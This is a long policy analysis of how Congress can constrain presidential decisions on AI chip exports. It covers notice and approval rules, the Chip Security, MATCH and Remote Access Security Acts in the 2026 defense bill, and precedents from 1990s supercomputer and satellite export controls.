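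The first concerned missiles for Saudi Arabia in 1986. The House voted 356–62 and the Senate 73–22 to block the sale, both well over two-thirds. President Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution and removed the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package, which some senators feared terrorists would obtain. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, 66–34, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

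The other three vetoes came in 2019. The Trump administration declared an emergency over Iran, which let it skip the arms sale law's review period for 22 deals with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. The Senate passed 22 resolutions against the deals, with at most 53 votes in favor. The House passed three of those, on guided bombs and related equipment for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, by about 238 votes to 190. Trump vetoed all three. The Senate voted 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41 to override him, short of the two-thirds majority required.

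With all members present, the sponsors would have needed 14 more senators and about 52 more representatives. The process was also slow, taking 54 days from the introduction of the resolutions to the last votes. A chip sale to China might divide the president's party more than those sales did, but the 1986 case shows that even very large majorities can shrink after the president vetoes a resolution and offers a concession.

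Unlike the arms sale law, Mast's texts have no emergency exception, so a president could not skip the notice by declaring a chip sale urgent.

### What notice can do without a vote

The review process is stronger than a count of vetoes suggests, because a president may change or abandon a sale to avoid a fight with Congress. In 1986, Reagan dropped Stingers from a missile sale to Saudi Arabia to save the rest of it. In 1985, after he proposed selling aircraft and missiles to Jordan, the Senate voted 97–1 to delay the sale unless Jordan entered direct peace talks with Israel. Reagan signed the delay into law and shelved the sale early the next year.

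Congress exerts some of its strongest pressure before formal notice. By custom, the State Department shows proposed arms sales to the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees and usually waits if one of them objects. In 2018 Bob Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, placed such a hold on guided bombs for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. It lasted nearly a year, until the administration used its emergency declaration to bypass it. In February 2025 the State Department went ahead with billions of dollars in arms for Israel despite an objection from Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee.

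These holds work only as long as the executive respects them. BIS has no comparable custom for chip licenses, but one might develop if the bureau had to send every application to the same two committees. Officials need those committees for other legislation, and ignoring a chairman from the president's own party would be especially awkward.

Publicity is the more certain benefit. Mast released the licensing data in November 2026, months after BIS had approved the sales. Under his bill, the committees would have received each application at least 30 days before approval, when criticism could still affect the decision. They would also have known which buyers the administration was prepared to vouch for.

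Notice would also slow summit deals a little. If a president promised Xi Jinping a shipment of H200s, BIS could not license it for at least a month, and officials would have to put their reasons in writing. A president determined to make the sale could wait. It is hard to know how often notice would deter a sale, because nobody outside the government sees the sales that officials decide not to propose.

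### Requiring approval instead

Under a disapproval rule, a sale goes ahead if Congress does nothing. Congress could instead forbid a sale until both houses pass a law approving it. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, suggested in 1984 that Congress could use such a rule to regain much of the power it had lost in *Chadha*. Either house could again stop the executive by declining to pass a law, which the Constitution allows.

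The table assumes that every member votes and that the president and vice president want the sale.

| Rule | Votes needed to stop the sale | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by both houses, used for arms sales before *Chadha* | 218 representatives and 51 senators | Sale proceeds |
| Disapproval by joint resolution | 290 representatives and 67 senators | Sale proceeds |
| Approval required, with a fast track | 218 representatives or 51 senators | No sale |
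| Approval required, without a fast track | 218 representatives or 41 senators | No sale |

Congress already uses both rules for agreements to share civilian nuclear technology. An agreement that meets certain safeguards takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it, while one that needs an exemption takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. India did not allow international inspectors into all its nuclear sites, so President George W. Bush needed Congress to approve his 2008 agreement with the country. The House approved it 298–117 and the Senate 86–13. A controversial deal can therefore pass under an approval rule if the president works for it.

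Requiring congressional approval would suit chip licenses less well than nuclear agreements, which are rare, because companies may file many chip applications in a year. A busy Congress could block harmless sales by not getting to a vote, and members could hold up a license to win something unrelated. Chipmakers would also have even more reason to lobby individual members. Congress could limit these problems by requiring approval only for the largest sales or the most powerful chips, and by guaranteeing a prompt vote.

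The temporary Blackwell ban already works much like an approval rule. While it lasts, a president who wants to allow sales of those chips to China must get Congress to change the law, and 41 senators can stop him by refusing to end debate. For the H200, opponents of a sale would have to pass a law, and 34 senators could save the sale by sustaining a veto. If Congress kept the definitions in Banks's April bill, the TPP limit of 21,000 determines which of these situations applies to a chip already on the market, and BIS may be able to raise that limit once the 18 months are over.

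## Chip requirements written into law and how the bills advanced

The temporary ban on Blackwell sales is one of three chip measures in the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Chip Security Act would help BIS catch smuggled chips, and the MATCH Act would keep allied companies from selling China the machines it needs to make its own chips. As of the evening of December 9, 2026, none of the three was law. Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* that Congress had added the MATCH Act to the final bill the day before and that a vote was possible that week.

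Two related bills fared differently. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear power to regulate rented computing. The GAIN AI Act would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the previous year's defense bill.

### Proof that a chip has not been smuggled

BIS has few ways of knowing whether advanced chips stay in Malaysia after an exporter ships them there. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address this problem. Tom Cotton sponsored it in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026).

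Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, which is a looser requirement than the chip tracking people often say the bill mandates. Commerce would choose the mechanism. It could be an inspection of the data center, a statement from the company or a location signal from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

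The location signal is the most demanding option. A server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal travels both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a congested network also causes delays.

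Inspections are easier to cheat. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, would prefer random or short-notice visits like those of nuclear inspectors. Commerce could order surprise visits under the committee's wording, but it would not have to. Neither an inspection nor a location signal reveals whether a Chinese company is renting the chip from abroad.

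Commerce would also have a year to issue a final rule on reporting. If the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, the company would have to inform BIS after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This is stricter than a duty to report known smuggling because it would cover any chip that stopped responding, so BIS might receive many reports about broken equipment. The committee also told Commerce to consult the public while writing this rule, a step that BIS can normally skip under ECRA.

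The text gives a reluctant administration considerable discretion. Commerce must require verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law. An official who thought location signals were still experimental could accept audits instead. Commerce would then have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it found any appropriate, another two years in which it "may" require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, a stronger mechanism might not become compulsory until late 2030, if at all.

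Congress loosened these terms as the bill advanced. The original bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), defined a mechanism as something built into the software or hardware, or as a physical security measure. A redraft filed with the House Rules Committee that July added examples, beginning with periodic audits. According to Rehman, the original set a 180-day deadline for the first requirement, made the assessment due after one year, and said Commerce "shall" require any stronger mechanisms it judged appropriate. Rehman suspects pressure from the chip industry. Stan reports that the final defense bill keeps the one-year deadline and still lets Commerce accept audits or location checks.

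The sponsors also made a commercial argument, writing in their original findings that better detection of smuggling could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. For example, BIS would have less reason to refuse a Malaysian buyer if it could tell where the chips were.

### Chipmaking machines from allies

The MATCH Act addresses the gap that the Biden administration tried to close by negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The bill would also remove a commercial disadvantage for American toolmakers, which have lost Chinese orders that foreign rivals can still accept.

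Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House in April 2026. The Senate bill's sponsors included Chuck Schumer and the Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch. The first version of the act would have banned sales of all deep ultraviolet lithography machines to China and named five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

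The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt controls that match American ones. If they failed to, it would require BIS to claim authority over allied machines built with American technology, as FDD Action (2026) explains in its endorsement. BIS already has this power under the foreign direct product rule, but it can currently exempt countries, as it did the Netherlands and Japan in 2024.

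If the president signed the defense bill in mid-December 2026, the 150 days would end in mid-May 2027. That is a short time for a foreign government to negotiate and change its regulations. After BIS announced its controls in October 2022, the Netherlands took about eleven months to begin applying similar ones, and its government was more willing then.

Congress softened the bill before putting it in the final text. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies are currently allowed to sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Companies would also need a license to service equipment at Chinese factories. This could have a faster effect than a ban on new sales, because lithography machines need regular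 maintenance and spare parts. The text exempts foreign-owned factories in China, which should protect the large memory plants that Samsung and SK Hynix run there.

The MATCH Act's rules would expire after five years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* said earlier in the year that the bill would make American policy "almost immutable", but the expiry date makes that description outdated. Five years from December 2026 would still bind the next president for almost three years, whereas the Blackwell ban could end before Trump leaves office. After the MATCH Act's rules expired, BIS could keep the same controls under ECRA if the president wanted them.

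The executive would also keep some influence in the meantime, because Commerce would presumably decide whether a new Dutch rule matches the American one. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with The Hague could accept a fairly weak match.

### Rented computing

The Remote Access Security Act would extend the president's export control authority under ECRA to remote access, so BIS could require a license for renting chips remotely. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate must also pass it.

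The bill would give BIS a power but set no deadline for using it. BIS's November 2026 rule has since restricted much of this business, so a clear statute would matter most in court and for data centers inside the United States, which the rule does not cover.

According to McGuire, the defense bill would direct Commerce to require a license for remote access to AI chips. BIS might argue that its November rule already does this, but the statute would prevent a later administration from repealing the requirement by press release, as BIS tried to do with the AI Diffusion Rule.

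| Measure | Duty | Deadline | Left to the executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require proof that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations | One year | Which method to require, and whether to require stronger ones later |
| MATCH Act | Apply US controls to allied equipment if allies do not match them | 150 days for allies; rules end after five years | Licenses for servicing; presumably, whether an ally's rules match |
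| Remote Access Security Act | None, but adds remote access to ECRA | None | Whether and how to use the power |
| Remote access provision in the defense bill | Issue a license requirement | Not reported | Which applications to approve |

### How the GAIN AI Act disappeared

In 2025 Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren tried to attach the GAIN AI Act to the defense bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate passed its defense bill with this provision that October by 77 votes to 20. The House bill did not include it.

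Nvidia objected that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because American customers were not short of chips. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill. Both had a clear interest in it, since they buy Nvidia's chips and would have been given priority.

When the House and Senate pass different defense bills, a small group of committee and party leaders usually settles the differences in private. They can drop a provision that appears in only one bill without any member having to vote against it in public. In December 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act after the lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed, and the president signed the defense bill later that month.

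As with the ZTE ban in 2018, the Senate had voted on the bill as a whole, and the White House only had to persuade a few negotiators to drop one provision.

BIS kept part of the idea when it opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, requiring sellers to show that the sales would not interfere with American orders. The AI OVERWATCH Act includes a similar certification.

### From the committee vote to the Senate bill

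The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, ten months after Huizenga introduced it (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee approved the MATCH Act on April 22 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*).

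Neither bill was close to becoming law after a unanimous committee vote, because each still needed a vote by the whole House, time on the Senate floor and the president's signature. In July, supporters moved to add both bills and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, and a president who objects to one part can block it only by vetoing the whole bill.

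But the chip bills were now exposed to disputes unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's defense bill in July because they opposed the war with Iran. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposing it for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a contested voter identification bill. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that bill.

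### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang

The political mood changed in November. According to The Business Times, US prosecutors were examining whether Nvidia customer Megaspeed had taken part in efforts to smuggle Nvidia products to China, and a federal indictment alleges that the company helped divert AI technology there. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

US officials also allege that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, has links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied. Jensen Huang told Congress that he had been in an intimate relationship with her. Lawmakers wanted to know whether the relationship had endangered national security and whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China. Shepardson and Freifeld report that he denied sharing sensitive information. He was due to testify again on December 10, behind closed doors, to the House Intelligence Committee. By then Nvidia had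 rehired him as chief executive, and an investor had sued the board over that decision.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on December 3 to let the three chip bills into the defense bill. His approval was the last one needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The Business Times reported that support for tighter controls grew after Jensen Huang's public Senate hearing. It also reported that Scott had given his approval, and House and Senate leaders had agreed, before Scott opened the hearing. Huang's answers therefore cannot have won Scott's approval, although they may have made the bills harder to remove afterward.

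The wider scandal probably helped. Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a chip provision in the Senate's defense bill in 2025, and a year later it was in a much weaker position to ask for favors. But the July agreement came before the scandal, and Congress had softened some of the terms by December, which would have made the package easier to accept even without the scandal.

### The December text

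On December 8, Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, released the House text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. Besides defense, the House included forest management and water projects, so many members have a local reason to vote for the bill. The SAVE America Act does not appear among the titles of its nine divisions.

The Senate released its own draft the same day. Stan cites a Politico report that the two drafts contain identical language on export controls. Negotiators had earlier removed the GAIN AI Act, which was in only one chamber's bill, but this time they had no such difference to settle. Both chambers still had to pass the same text of the whole bill.

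Congress was willing to bind the executive for longer on cars than on chips. The same defense bill would ban Chinese vehicles from the United States until at least 2042, while the Blackwell ban would last at least 18 months. General Motors, Toyota and other carmakers lobbied for the vehicle ban, which would protect them from competition, whereas Nvidia would lose sales under the Blackwell ban.

### Who could still stop it

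| Who | How they could stop the chip measures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | Refuse to hold a vote, or refuse to let a bill into the defense package | Mast's committee approved the bills in spring; Scott agreed on December 3 |
| Armed services and party leaders | Leave a measure out of the final text | They dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 and kept three bills in 2026 |
| 41 senators | Refuse to end debate | Democrats blocked the Senate defense bill in July |
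| President | Veto the whole bill | Congress had not sent him the bill by December 9 |

Scott could have stopped the package even though he leads neither armed services committee. His committee has jurisdiction over export controls, and the defense negotiators usually leave out provisions under another committee's jurisdiction if its chair objects. A company that wants to defeat a chip bill can therefore focus on a few such people. For example, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the chairmen and senior minority members of the two armed services committees.

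The approaching end of the congressional term gave the president some extra leverage in December. If Congress adjourns before his ten days to consider a bill are up, and he cannot return it, the bill dies unless he signs it, and Congress cannot override him. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so he could block a defense bill that reached him after December 22 by not signing it, and the new Congress would have to start again.

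An ordinary veto would be riskier for Trump. He vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, mainly over the legal protection of social media companies and the names of military bases. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The close House vote in July 2026 suggests this year's bill had less support, though the final version gained provisions that members of both parties wanted.

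Congress can move quickly. The final text came out less than a month after Huang's resignation, which was possible because members had already spent months writing the bills and bargaining over them. Before that, the Chip Security Act had waited ten months for a committee vote. Because the act sets a one-year deadline, Commerce might not have to require any mechanism until December 2027, about 31 months after Huizenga introduced the bill. BIS, by contrast, can stop a single company's shipments in a day.

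### Can companies track their chips?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster answered in November that Nvidia's own representatives had put nothing in writing, but that their reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this.

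Foster's account is not conclusive, because he is a sponsor recalling a private conversation. The bill's wording is a better answer to the association, since Commerce may require only feasible techniques and can accept audits, which companies know how to carry out. The drawback for supporters is that the more easily a company can comply, the less the bill will do against a determined smuggler.

The industry also has reason to fear that tracking will drive away customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls in Congress for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone hidden access. A chip can report its location without letting anyone control the chip, but foreign buyers would have to trust an American company's assurance that no one could control theirs. Huizenga's supporters can reply that BIS would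 license more chips for a country whose buyers accepted location checks.

### Objections from The Hague and Beijing

The Dutch government campaigned openly against the MATCH Act, calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing that "we don't want unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the bill went "way too far" and flew to Washington on December 9 to lobby officials and lawmakers.

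Supporters can point out that the bill gives allies 150 days to write their own rules, under which Dutch officials would still license ASML. This does not fully answer Berendsen, because a government that must adopt a particular policy or have another country impose it is hardly making an independent decision. But the bill would change the bargaining more than it would change Washington's claim of authority. Washington has made the same threat for years, and the current Dutch controls are partly a result of it.

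A statutory threat is more credible than one that BIS can quietly drop, but it is less useful in negotiations. American negotiators could no longer offer the Netherlands a lasting exemption in return for, say, stricter limits on servicing alone. They would have to persuade the Dutch to match the American controls or else apply the American rules, which might make the Dutch less helpful with inspections and investigations.

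The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, also disputed the security argument, saying that ASML's exports will not give China a technological advantage, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Finance Minister Heinen on MATCH Act* (2026). He is right that the machines China can buy are well behind ASML's best. But a factory can print finer circuits with an older deep ultraviolet machine by printing the same layer several times. The Chinese company SMIC has made advanced processors for Huawei this way. The method is slow and wastes many chips, so restricting the machines and their maintenance could still limit how many AI chips China makes.

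ASML warned Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. Beijing had already denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's own use of rare earth controls weakens that complaint in principle, but it makes the threat of retaliation more believable. Retaliation might hurt Dutch and other European manufacturers, which had no vote on the American law.

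### Are the existing rules enough?

The Megaspeed allegations somewhat support Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that the existing rules only need enforcing. If Megaspeed did divert chips to China, it broke rules already in force, and another ban on selling the same chips would not have stopped it.

Bessent's argument gives reasonable grounds to expect little from the Blackwell ban, but it supports the Chip Security Act. BIS cannot enforce a restriction on where chips go without knowing where they are, and audits or location checks would give it evidence it now lacks. The argument does not apply to the tools McGuire described, which companies can legally sell to China under existing rules.

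The administration's record makes Bessent's assurance harder to accept. For about a year, exporters could not tell whether BIS was enforcing the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. A statute would have made it clearer that the requirement still applied, but Congress would still have depended on BIS to investigate violations. Congress would also depend on Commerce under the Chip Security Act, because Commerce would choose the mechanism and read the reports.

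## What happened when Congress fixed earlier technology controls by law

A common objection to setting chip limits by statute is that chips improve much faster than Congress amends laws. In the late 1990s, Congress legislated on two other fast-moving technologies, supercomputers and commercial satellites, after reports that American companies had helped foreign weapons programs. It let the president raise the limit on computers but gave him no way to undo its decision on satellites. Both laws caused problems, but the satellite law was much harder to correct.

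### The supercomputer law

In the 1990s the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of total processing performance (TPP). In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the limit to 1,500 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2003). In January 1996 President Clinton relaxed the controls again and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a license, but they needed one to sell military buyers anything above 2,000.

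Exporters had to judge for themselves which kind of buyer they had. In 1997 companies shipped several computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law that November. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the procedure:

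1. An exporter planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country notified Commerce.
2. Commerce forwarded the notice within 24 hours to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the government's arms control agency.
3. If any of these agencies objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter had to apply for a license. Otherwise it could ship.
4. Commerce had to check on every such computer after delivery.

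The president could raise the 2,000 level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report on the supply of comparable computers from other countries, "all potential uses of military significance", and the effect of those uses on American security. He could also take countries off the list after 120 days' notice, but not China or Russia, because Congress had barred the removal of nuclear powers outside NATO.

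### When desktop computers reached the limit

In mid-1999 a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III chip could reach about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. GAO reported that by October AMD was selling a chip rated at 2,130 and Motorola one rated at 2,469. Apple used the Motorola chip in its Power Mac G4 and advertised the machine as a supercomputer. The law required only notice and a short wait unless an agency objected, although Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes a ban on sales to 50 countries.

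On July 1, 1999, Clinton announced that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were so common that the government could no longer control them. He raised the license limit for civilian buyers immediately, but by law he could not change the notice level until January 23, 2000. The White House complained in *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) that the wait kept it from responding to new technology, and asked for one month instead. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

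| In force from | Limit for Tier 3 (MTOPS) | Computers on the market or expected soon |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 | Pentium III desktop in mid-1999: about 1,300 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 | Server with four Pentium III chips in mid-2000: 6,250 |
| August 2000 | 12,500 | Server with eight Pentium III chips in mid-2000: 12,251 |
| February 2001 | 28,000 | Eight-chip server in early 2001: 26,000 |
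| March 2001 | 85,000 | New desktops in 2001: 2,000 to 6,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips: about 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in a little over four years, so the statute did not keep it fixed for long. BIS has not changed its main threshold for AI chips since October 2023, although it has no such statute to slow it down.

The waiting period may even have encouraged larger increases. If officials could not raise a limit for six months, they had a reason to set it for the chips they expected by then. Harold Johnson of GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000) that the executive had relaxed controls based on anticipated sales, before it knew actual sales. Clinton's chief of staff said in the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John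 Podesta* (2001) that the statute had in effect put the administration on a six-month review cycle.

The notices led to few license applications. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 high-performance computers for Tier 3 countries, including 1,924 for China. Only 141 of the 4,092 needed a license. Some exporters may have avoided suspicious buyers because they had to give notice, but nobody measured that. The notices stopped after March 2001 because the notice level had risen to the level at which every exporter needed a license.

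Commerce also fell behind on its inspections. GAO found that Commerce had done 104 of the 390 checks the law required. By January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 checks, some of them on computers no longer advanced enough to control. An official testified that China had refused access to some advanced machines.

### What GAO found

In December 2000 GAO called the controls on computers ineffective. The MTOPS rating depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and left out other factors in performance, such as how quickly the chip can retrieve data from memory. Experts had found that a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Clustering was a more serious problem, because engineers had linked ordinary computers into systems of about 70,000 MTOPS when a single machine needed a license only above 28,000.

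The Clinton administration largely agreed. In January 2001 it concluded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware", according to the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001). It wanted to drop most controls and concentrate on software for designing weapons, but believed that the 1997 law required it to keep using MTOPS for Tier 3. It therefore raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, which the Pentagon thought relatively unskilled people could reach by networking uncontrolled computers. It also asked Congress to repeal the requirements. The Senate voted 85–14 in September 2001 for an export control bill that included the repeal, but the bill never became law.

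President George W. Bush abandoned MTOPS in 2006, although Congress had not repealed the law. Wassenaar Arrangement members had agreed on a new formula, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put into American regulations. Bush then notified Congress of a level in the new unit, according to the White House (2006). The law was apparently less rigid than Clinton's officials had thought, but the government had kept a discredited measure for five more years.

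GAO also reviewed the presidents' reports justifying the increases and found every one inadequate. The first, in 1999, discussed the health of the American computer industry but did not assess how foreign military uses of the computers would affect American security. The report of August 2000 covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. In 2002, GAO criticized the increase to 190,000 MTOPS on similar grounds.

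A fuller report might have shown Congress how the 2006 change would affect licensing. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions, and under the new level all but one could have gone to countries such as China without a license or conditions, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The Defense Department objected that a complete list of military uses was impractical. GAO replied that the executive branch had not asked Congress to change the requirement.

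The increases all took effect anyway, because Congress had attached no penalty to an incomplete report. Officials probably would not have reasoned better without the law. In 1998 GAO found that Clinton's 1996 relaxation, which came before the law, rested on a university study with little evidence for its main conclusion. The reporting requirement at least gave Congress and GAO a written argument to criticize.

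Congress set no expiry date, and presidents were still sending Congress these reports nearly twenty years after the shipments that prompted the law. Barack Obama raised the level again in 2011, and another report followed in June 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. President Trump delegated the job to Commerce in 2017.

### Satellites on Chinese rockets

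American companies began launching satellites from China in the early 1990s because Chinese rockets were cheap. Three of the launches failed. A satellite built by Hughes broke apart during its launch in December 1992, and a rocket carrying another Hughes satellite exploded in January 1995. In February 1996 a new Long March 3B carrying a satellite built by Space Systems/Loral veered off course seconds after liftoff and crashed near the launch site, killing at least six people.

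Insurers wanted an independent review of the 1996 crash before they covered more launches. Loral's engineers led the review, which included people from Hughes. Loral gave the Chinese a draft of the findings, which concerned the rocket's guidance system, before the State Department had approved it. Long March rockets are closely related to China's long-range missiles, so advice on making the rockets reliable could also help with the missiles. Pentagon analysts concluded in 1997 that the episode had harmed national security.

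The affair became a scandal in 1998, partly because Loral's chairman was a leading donor to Clinton's party. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether Loral and Hughes had transferred technology. In October 1998, months before the committee finished, Congress passed the fiscal 1999 defense act, which moved commercial satellites and their parts from Commerce's control to the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the government's charges, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, paid $32 million.

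The move took effect in March 1999 and reversed decisions by Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton, who had transferred commercial satellites to Commerce between 1992 and 1996. A company now needed State's approval to sell a communications satellite even to a Canadian or French operator, and often to discuss its technical details with one. The owner of a European satellite with a single controlled American part also needed American permission to send it elsewhere. Presidents normally decide what belongs on the munitions list, but Congress had fixed this entry by law and provided no way for the president to remove it.

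### How much business did the law cost?

Estimates of the damage vary widely. In The Space Review in 2006, Ryan Zelnio put the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at an average of 83% before the transfer and 50% afterward. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that the United States had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by BIS and the Air Force Research Laboratory, space companies attributed lost sales of roughly $600 million a year to the munitions rules. All of these figures come from the industry or its advocates.

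The fall in market share had other causes too. American manufacturers did unusually well in the late 1990s, when they were building dozens of satellites for two American telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar. Both networks went bankrupt, and the telecommunications crash then reduced orders everywhere. Meanwhile, European manufacturers merged into larger companies with government support. An estimate that uses the late 1990s as its baseline will therefore attribute some of the decline from these causes to the law.

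The law did, however, give foreign satellite makers a selling point. The French company Alcatel advertised satellites without controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one of them in 2007. If a customer chose such a satellite to avoid American paperwork, an American manufacturer probably lost that sale because of the law. The State Department later accused an American supplier of selling controlled parts for these satellites, so customers could not be sure that buying one would free them from American rules.

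### Did it protect anything?

The law ended the practice that had worried Congress, which was American engineers investigating Chinese launch failures. No American-built satellite has flown on a Chinese rocket since 1999. China also lost launch customers. It is harder to show that the law slowed China's missile development. Long March rockets flew without a failure from October 1996 until 2009. Supporters of the law could say that Loral's advice contributed to this record and that Congress was right to prevent more of it, but the record also shows that China soon managed well without American help.

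Strict control was always harder to justify for sales to allies, which did not involve Chinese rockets. The House voted in 2009 to let the president move satellites off the munitions list, but the Senate did not act. That October, Congress ordered the Departments of Defense and State to assess the risks. In April 2012 they reported that most communications satellites could safely return to Commerce Department control. Congress then used the defense act for fiscal 2013, which became law in January 2013, to repeal the requirement that satellites be on the munitions list. The new rules for most satellites took effect in November 2014.

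Congress took more than 14 years to undo its 1998 decision, and then did so only in part. The 2013 law returned discretion to the president for most of the world but kept a ban on sending satellites to China or launching them there. The president can waive the ban case by case if he finds that a waiver is in the national interest and notifies Congress first. This division would have made more sense in 1998, because it restricts the country that caused the concern without imposing the same limits on allies.

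### A fixed number or a formula

Suppose Congress fixes a TPP limit of 21,000 for AI chips in December 2026, when an ordinary graphics card has a TPP of 5,000. The graphics card figure is realistic, since Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card launched in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300 and already exceeds BIS's threshold of 4,800. Suppose also, for illustration, that all chips improve by 40% a year.

The card would reach the limit after about 4.3 years, in early 2031, because 5,000 × 1.4^4.3 is roughly 21,000. From then on, exporters would need a license to sell an ordinary graphics card, much as Apple had to give notice of its desktop exports in 1999. If chip performance doubled every year, the card would reach the limit in January 2029.

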